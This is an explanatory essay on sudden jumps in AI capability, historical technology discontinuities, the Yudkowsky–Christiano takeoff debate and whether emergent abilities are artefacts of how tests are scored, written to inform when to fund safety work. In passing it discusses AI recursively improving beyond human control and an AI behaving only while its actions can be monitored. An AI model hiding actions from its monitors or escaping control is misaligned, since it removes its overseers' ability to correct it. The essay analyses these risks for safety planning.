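# Sudden Jumps in AI Capability and the Timing of Spending on Safety

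## What is a sudden jump in AI, and why does it bear on when to pay for safety?

A sudden jump in artificial intelligence (AI), or discontinuity, is a single advance on some measure that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI companies, governments and charitable funders pay for work meant to keep AI safe, and they have to decide when to spend as well as how much. If dangerous abilities develop slowly and visibly, a funder can wait to see what the danger looks like and then pay for protection that fits. If they appear within weeks, there won't be time to turn unspent money into protection. But waiting also has advantages, because later researchers will know more about the systems and will have better AI to help them.

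### Four shapes of progress

Suppose a measure of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year and, under steady growth, would continue at that rate. In a one-time jump, a single new model adds, say, 30 points, or three years' worth of progress, and then the old rate resumes. In an acceleration, the measure gains nothing immediately, but the rate rises permanently to perhaps 20 points a year. After three years, the measure reaches the same level in both cases, and from then on it is higher under the acceleration. The jump shortens a safety planner's schedule by three years once, while the acceleration halves the time left before every later milestone.

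The remaining shape is a tipping point, a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a new state that is often hard to reverse. In AI the feedback is usually recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the organisation's main concern was rapid progress driven by AI's own research. In a toy model, each unit of progress makes AI a better researcher, which helps produce k further units, each of which produces k more. One unit grows to 2 in total if k is 0.5, and to 10 if k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

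A threshold effect, in which a small change in a cause produces a large change in the result, can also occur without any feedback. The programmer Simon Willison thought he saw one in November 2025, when two new models were only slightly better than their predecessors but seemed to cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve many harder coding problems.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, represents these shapes as curves. A straight line represents steady growth. Two separate lines, one for older models and one for models trained to reason before they answer, allow for both a jump and a change of rate. A hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), goes to infinity at the date t₀. Its rate of change is (y − a)²/b, so growth becomes four times as fast each time the height above the base, a, doubles, roughly as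 it would under strong feedback.

The shapes are much easier to define than to tell apart. Rein told AXRP that fitting bent lines to 10 or 15 data points is "pretty sketchy". The result also depends on which data are included. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models from the AI company Anthropic are consistent with one step up and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that including its unreleased models rules this out. The same uncertainty affects forecasts. According to METR (2026), changing a single parameter in one well-known forecasting model, which sets how sharply progress bends upwards, can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

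### The measures, and why the scale matters

Three measures come up again and again in arguments about AI progress.

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model (the model produced by the first phase of training) predicts the next piece of unseen text or code, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and a much later model at about 0.76. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct next piece therefore rose from roughly 37% to 47%.

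A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates horizons from more than a hundred software tasks. METR explains that a four-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for four hours, and that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

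The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty on a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale's numbers by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The table lists Epoch AI's scores for four OpenAI models next to rounded time horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

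| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings of time horizon since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 30 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 8.5 |

Take the last step, from o1 to GPT-5. Before it, the ECI had risen by about 8.6 points a year, so a gain of 7.7 points was worth some 11 months of earlier progress, and it took just under 8. Counting doublings of the time horizon also gives about 11 months. Now count in minutes. The horizon had grown by about 14 minutes a year and then grew by 140, which is nearly ten years of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-5 was a discontinuity in minutes and a fairly ordinary release in ECI points. (The ECI scores have wide margins, 115 to 133 for GPT-4, so nothing should rest on a point or two.)

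AI capability has no natural unit that stays the same size along the whole scale, as a centimetre does on a ruler, so no scale is clearly the right one. Test results mostly rank models. A model that beats another on many different tests is probably more capable, but how much more capable depends on the convention used. The ECI assumes an S-shaped curve between capability and score, on which a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts for as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. A curve of another shape might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Hours are an imperfect measure too, because a task can take people a hundred times longer without being a hundred times harder in any other sense. The tests also change as models improve, since METR mostly writes tasks that current models fail and that models a year or two later might pass.

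Log-perplexity looks more like a physical measurement, but nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so this loss cannot reach zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove an eighth of the avoidable loss if the minimum were zero, but half of it if the minimum were 0.60.

Changing the scale used to measure capability does not change the month in which a model first did a particular thing, or the number of months between two such firsts. A funder probably also learns more by asking how many months will pass between the first clear sign of a dangerous ability and the danger itself, and whether that is long enough to get a protection working.

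### Loss, ability and harm can jump separately

People who talk about "a jump in AI" often conflate a model's inputs and training loss, its measured ability, and the harm that people or AI systems do in the world. These don't always change together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Over the same period, the ECI, a measure of ability, rose from 126 to 152. Most of that gain came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, and OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering loss. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, which may make the loss comparison somewhat less exact, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

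A model can also gain abilities abruptly while its loss falls smoothly. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76, and that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi accepts the account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because everything about these models has been improving at once. That doubt seems right. The episode is decent evidence that such abrupt gains can happen, but poor evidence that any particular loss triggers them.

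The link from ability to harm is even looser. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a leading benchmark's tests. Some jobs are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time, so a model could improve for years with little practical effect and then have a large effect as it gains the last few percentage points. Harm also depends on who has access, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can raise the danger of misuse overnight with no change in the model's ability. Safety spending is supposed to prevent harm, but the worst harms have not happened, so there is no past record of them to plot.

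### What safety money buys, and how long it takes

Safety investment here means money, labour or computing power spent on safety research, defences, evaluation or the institutions that use them. Some of it works almost immediately. For example, a company with a good monitoring system can buy more computing power and monitor more of its models' activity the same week, so it has little reason to buy that computing power years ahead.

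Other parts have a long lead time, the delay between deciding to build a protection and having it work. Good tests are slow to make. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure a time horizon at 99% reliability. Getting two specialists to attempt each of just fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Inspections are slow too. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for a single investigation of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The time needed for research is the hardest to predict. OpenAI proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they have, for example, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and nobody can say how long that successor will take to invent.

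Lead times matter more when companies tie their promises to AI capability rather than to dates. For example, Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development, by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Faster progress brings that deadline forward without necessarily speeding up the security work.

### Hazard, probability and the break-even rule

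The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the monthly rates is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe by the end of the period is 1 − e^(−H). At 1% a month for two years, H is 0.24 and the probability is 21%. The probability is lower than 24% because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not happened already. The chance of getting through all 24 months is 0.99^24, or about 79%, which is very close to e^(−0.24).

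The same total can build up in different ways. If the hazard is 0.5% a month for the first year and 1.5% a month for the second, the two-year risk is still 21%. A defence that halves the hazard in the second year alone brings the risk down to 14%, compared with 16% under a constant hazard. A defence that halves it only in the first year brings the risk down to 19%. A jump whose date everybody knew would therefore be a reason to have protection ready late, but waiting is risky when the date is unknown.

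The simplest rule for timing compares spending the same money now or later. A unit spent now buys 1 unit of protection. A unit spent later buys g units if the danger has not yet arrived, and nothing if it has, where g is above 1 if knowledge and tools improve in the meantime. If q is the chance that the danger has arrived by then, waiting buys g(1 − q) units on average. Waiting is better only if this is greater than 1, which means q must be below 1 − 1/g. That limit is about 9% for g = 1.1, one third for g = 1.5, and two thirds for g = 3.

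The hazard rate determines q. Over a wait with cumulative hazard H, waiting is better if g is greater than e^H. At a hazard rate of 1% a month, a two-year wait is worthwhile if safety work becomes more than 27% more productive, which seems a modest gain in a field whose tools change this fast. At 3% a month, productivity has to slightly more than double. People who favour waiting and people who favour haste can therefore both accept the rule and still disagree entirely about the values of H and g.

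AI that speeds up its own development raises both numbers, because it brings danger closer and supplies cheap labour for safety research. OpenAI expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to permit the full acceleration that might be possible in pretraining. That is an informed guess from a company with a stake in the matter, and g is still the harder of the two numbers to estimate.

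The rule leaves out many things, including lead time. In the earlier example, the hazard jumps from 0.5% to 1.5% after a year. If protection works as soon as it is paid for, H for waiting through the first year is 0.06, and g need only exceed 1.06 for waiting to be worthwhile. But if the protection takes a year to build, paying now delivers it at month 12, and paying a year later delivers it at month 24. Waiting then leaves people unprotected during the more dangerous second year, so H is 0.18 and g has to exceed 1.20.

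Funders can also split a real budget between the two periods, and the first million spent in either will usually buy more than the tenth. Some early work raises g by training people or finding out which problems are real, but some is wasted on systems that nobody builds. An early defence protects people during the wait as well as after it. More disasters may also follow the first, in which case late protection keeps some of its value after the first.

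A subtler problem is that g and q rise together. Suppose fast progress, with g = 3 and q = 0.8, and slow progress, with g = 1.2 and q = 0.05, are equally likely. Applying the rule to each case gives 0.6 and 1.14, which average 0.87, so spending now is better. Putting the average g and q into the rule instead gives 2.1 × 0.575, or about 1.2, which wrongly favors waiting. This overstates the value of waiting because the large gains come mostly in futures where the danger has probably already arrived.

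## How often have other technologies jumped?

The value of waiting depends partly on how likely AI is to jump. AI's history is too short to settle that by itself, but older technologies offer more cases. The small research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends (37 by another of its counts), from bridge spans to syphilis deaths, for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which ran until 2020. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

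### Measuring a jump in years

To find inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, the researchers drew on their own knowledge, searched online and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they chose something to measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, preferring measures with historical data.

They compared each new record with the rate of progress before it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Where earlier growth looked exponential, they extrapolated a constant percentage rate instead. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it.

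*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, from 63 events. Only 15 of the events caused robust discontinuities, and ten of those 15 caused large ones. The paper lists these ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
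| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
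| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

### Bombs, superconductors, aeroplanes and penicillin

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, which is two doublings. The atomic bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500, or 11 more doublings. At 500 years per doubling, that is about 5,600 years of progress, and AI Impacts' own calculation gives about 7,000. The figure depends heavily on treating the trend as exponential. If the trend is treated as linear, the old rate was 0.0015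 a year, and the same increase would equal three million years of progress.

Grace suggests several possible causes. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Also, by the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on costs is weak.

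Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material did this rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, to around 30 kelvin, roughly the limit that physicists thought their best theory implied. A year later, a new ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, a jump that AI Impacts equates to 140 years of progress at the old rate. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before, so this was an acceleration as well as a jump. Grace noticed the same combination elsewhere. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, we should expect more fast progress after a jump in AI.

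The jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic was a threshold effect. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the best ocean liners averaged in 1909. When an aeroplane finally had the range, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles caused a similar jump, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Discontinuities can be predictable, and Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen this one.

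Penicillin, by contrast, was not a jump on any measure that AI Impacts checked. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time it was introduced, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Among patients who actually took their treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have worked much better than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant.

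### What base rate can the study support?

About a third of the trends (32%) contained a large, robust discontinuity. In any given year a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one, or 1% per decade. Yet these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress because each was so large. The 14% is probably the more useful number for safety planning. If danger begins at some unknown level of capability, planners need to know the chance that AI will pass that level during a jump.

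But AI Impacts chose trends where someone already suspected a jump, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Some of the data are also poor. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, perhaps only because so few records survive. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

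How far ahead of trend a technology appears also depends on the curve used. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used British warships as a stand-in. Against a linear or exponential trend, the Great Eastern came about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

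Most of the jumps were in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the span of a bridge. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the rest. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had only two discontinuities in total, neither large. An engineer can greatly improve one feature by giving up others. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells were small and could be aimed only at something as large as a city.

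AI itself hardly appears in the study. Neither chess programs nor image recognition showed a ten-year jump, but the image-recognition trend covered only two years. Ten years is also too coarse a threshold for AI, because a jump worth two or three years of progress could use up all the time a funder had set aside for building a defence. The study would not have counted jumps that small, so it gives no useful rate for them. One in seven is a reasonable starting guess, though probably too high, for the chance of passing a danger level in a jump worth a century of progress.

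### Would human-level AI be an exception?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for expecting a jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The group found none of them convincing but considered the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress. By 2020 it had 63 events, and Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. The presumption against a jump in AI is therefore somewhat weaker than the group first thought.

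The best-known argument comes from human evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. The step from chimpanzees to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of the roughly 70-year history of AI research would be one year.

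Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could still produce enormous gains in both. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up such gains early and in small steps. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and shared knowledge.

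Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, is unpersuaded. In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of building nuclear plants. He concluded that some small design changes must unlock a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

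Christiano's reply is a good one, but it covers only the abilities that developers are trying to improve. He says neglected features of a technology change rapidly all the time, and the AI Impacts data on product features are consistent with this. Companies work hard to make AI better at programming, but presumably don't try to make it better at deceiving the people who monitor it. Some dangerous abilities are closely related to useful ones. For example, finding flaws in software is part of good programming. Those abilities should improve more smoothly, but there is less reason to expect smooth improvement in the others.

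Another argument is that AI lacks one key insight and will leap ahead when somebody finds it. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that broke the trend in computer play of the board game Go. Christiano answered that AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of lone programmers, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. He argued that the easy gains are gone where many companies already spend heavily. Yudkowsky replied that a crowded industry can still neglect some areas. Billions of dollars were going into better software at the time, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was building anything like AlphaGo. Here they disagree about whether the decisive step in AI will come from a part of the field where everybody is already investing, which no historical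 data set can settle.

A machine may also do nothing until its last component is in place. A nuclear reactor has the same threshold as the earlier toy model of AI feedback: the reaction keeps going only if each fission sets off at least one more on average. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical reactor preceded the first working one by about an hour. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, either through feedback from AI that does AI research or through a change in an AI's incentives. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions still has reason to behave, but it might not once it can hide all of them.

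Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and already matters a great deal. If some system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, he says, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and we should worry about the earlier system. Yudkowsky objects that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

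AI Impacts gives an economic reason for siding with Christiano. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so value for money would barely jump even though bullet speed did. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern. But the argument is only about what buyers get for their money, so the harm a weapon can do could still jump.

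Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a smooth trend line doesn't show which abilities will arrive when. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but nobody knows beforehand where on the line the important point lies. Christiano responded that he was happy to forecast benchmarks, revenue and usefulness, and that Yudkowsky couldn't claim surprises as victories without predicting something in advance. Both complaints seem fair.

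Gradual progress would help safety work, because researchers could test their methods on weaker AI first and governments would notice that something was happening. Christiano, who himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3–4% in the 2010s. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that this is much faster than any mainstream forecast, and concludes that resolving the dispute would change little for safety work. That conclusion seems too strong, because a defence that takes two years to build could be finished during a four-year takeoff but not during a four-week one.

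### What has happened since

Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on one disagreement, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, a gold-medal result. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

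Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so his win should double an observer's odds that he is the better guide. A failure would have moved the odds about 10% towards Christiano. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would learn little from it about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving.

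Some details favour Christiano. Both systems failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest, and he had given only a 4% chance that any AI would solve the hardest problem. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose techniques rather than a model built for the contest. The medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but it came from an area where many researchers were already working rather than from an unusual prototype outside the mainstream.

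Coding assistants have also developed more as Christiano predicted. He expected bad ones, then slightly less bad ones, and time horizons rose from 30 seconds to 3 hours through a series of usable models. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two, so this counts only slightly against him. Christiano was less accurate about the chip designer Nvidia, whose lead over its rivals he expected to shrink. By 2025 its share price had risen several times as much as that of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had offered as a comparison. Large leads can evidently last even when competitors spend heavily to catch up.

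The central disagreement remains untested. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one. Christiano can say that the fast growth is still to come. Yudkowsky never expected to see that growth, because he thinks regulation will keep most AI products from affecting the economy much until it is too late.

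## Do AI abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

Language models offer a smaller test of Yudkowsky's claim that a smooth trend doesn't show which abilities will arrive when. Their training loss falls smoothly and predictably as the models get larger. On some tests, though, small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the smaller models' scores did not predict it. Since 2022 they have argued about whether such abilities arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how the tests are scored, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as contested. Better tests could give a safety funder early warning if the suddenness comes from the scoring, but otherwise the funder may have to pay for protection before any test gives a reason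 to.

### The 2022 catalogue

The dispute began with models that are now several generations old. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden jumps. It measured each model's scale by the computation used to train it and by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). On three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Four- and five-digit sums required 175 billion parameters and about 13 times as much computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

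Experts can misread a score that stays flat as models grow. For example, on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture they had proposed, so more scale was enough.

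But the model size at which an ability appeared was not fixed. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice its size had failed, perhaps because its training data were better. Google researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Letting a model write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. Anyone who had assumed that models below the first threshold would lack an ability would have been wrong within months.

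### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows, say as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and scores only if every token is right, the expected score is about p^L. For long answers, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

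The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires every step to be right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 12% of 20-step tasks (0.90^20). At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

| Success per step | Average steps right out of 20 | 5-step tasks completed | 20-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 17% | 0.1% | Almost none |
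| 80% | 16 | 33% | 1% | Almost none |
| 90% | 18 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one 20-step task in 87, so on a test of 50 such tasks it has a 56% chance of completing none. A tester who saw no successes would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the tasks at all. Large gaps in size between models have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability that seemed to appear suddenly in the largest could have developed gradually over a 26-fold increase in size.

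All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a steep rise in scores, though not an instant one. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, it falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and then 2.5% over three years. On 20-step tasks where one mistake means failure, the model's success rate then rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%. If the error rate halves every three months, the same rise takes nine months. The time available to respond therefore depends on how fast errors are falling.

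The calculation treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Models that check their work can do better than the calculation predicts. A model that catches and corrects half of its errors raises its accuracy per step from 90% to 95%, which roughly triples its success rate on 20-step tasks.

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. The jump disappeared, and answers got steadily closer to correct as the models got larger. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

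They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the original examples came. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. On a list Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two methods. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

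Wei and colleagues had already considered exact match and found it an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on tests that didn't use it. Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold. On a question with two options, a model's grade goes from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49% to 51%. Its Brier score, the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tests, and these disappeared when the researchers used Brier scores instead.

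They also created jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild images. Average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images rebuilt within a chosen margin of error, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

This is strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. The BIG-Bench figure is weaker evidence. If most of the tests use those two scoring methods, most jumps would appear under them regardless of the cause. Also, with 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models, there are up to 88,000 combinations to search (the paper gives about a million), and some will probably show a jump by chance.

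The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. But in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger, unpredictable models, a conclusion his experiments don't support.

### When only the finished task counts

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post written in response, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the word "mirage". It compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get gradually higher in training but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks have a similar threshold. A proof fails if one step is false, and an attacker who gets through 19 of a network's 20 defences may still be locked out. On such tasks, a sudden gain in usefulness or danger is real even if nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

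How sudden a jump is depends partly on who is using the model. If a person can repair one mistake per task, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes 39% of 20-step tasks instead of 12%, and one that gets 80% right completes 7% instead of 1%. Skilled users therefore see the sharp rise in completed tasks earlier. A test in which the model works alone may not show this earlier rise.

The post's other objection seems more important to me than the hurdle, to judge by what a forecaster needs.

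Often nobody can list the steps of a task until someone has done it, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not show which new tasks the model will manage after a tenfold increase in computation. Schaeffer's method works well for addition, where every digit is a step that anyone can mark, but it helps much less with an unsolved problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think Schaeffer's paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

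### Tasks that stay at chance under any marking

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained even with partial-credit scoring. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its loss instead of its size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and models with equal losses scored about the same. This helps explain why Wei's size thresholds kept changing.

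On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tests are harder. The question format doesn't seem to explain the delay, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

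They rescored the two exams with continuous measures, including the Brier score, and the threshold remained. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, and lower scores are better. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model looks twice as good, but neither knows anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and no model scored that low until its loss fell to the threshold.

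Du and colleagues think the LaMDA result has the same flaw, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. They had to infer how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores, so their objection is plausible but not settled.

Another piece of evidence for gradual progress has a related problem. Wei and colleagues found that small models gave steadily more probability to the right answers even while their test scores stayed flat. But a model that learns that the answer to a sum is a number will give more probability to every number, right or wrong. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which right and wrong options became more probable together, and their probabilities diverged only near the end of training. A steady rise in the probability of right answers can therefore reflect something other than progress on the task.

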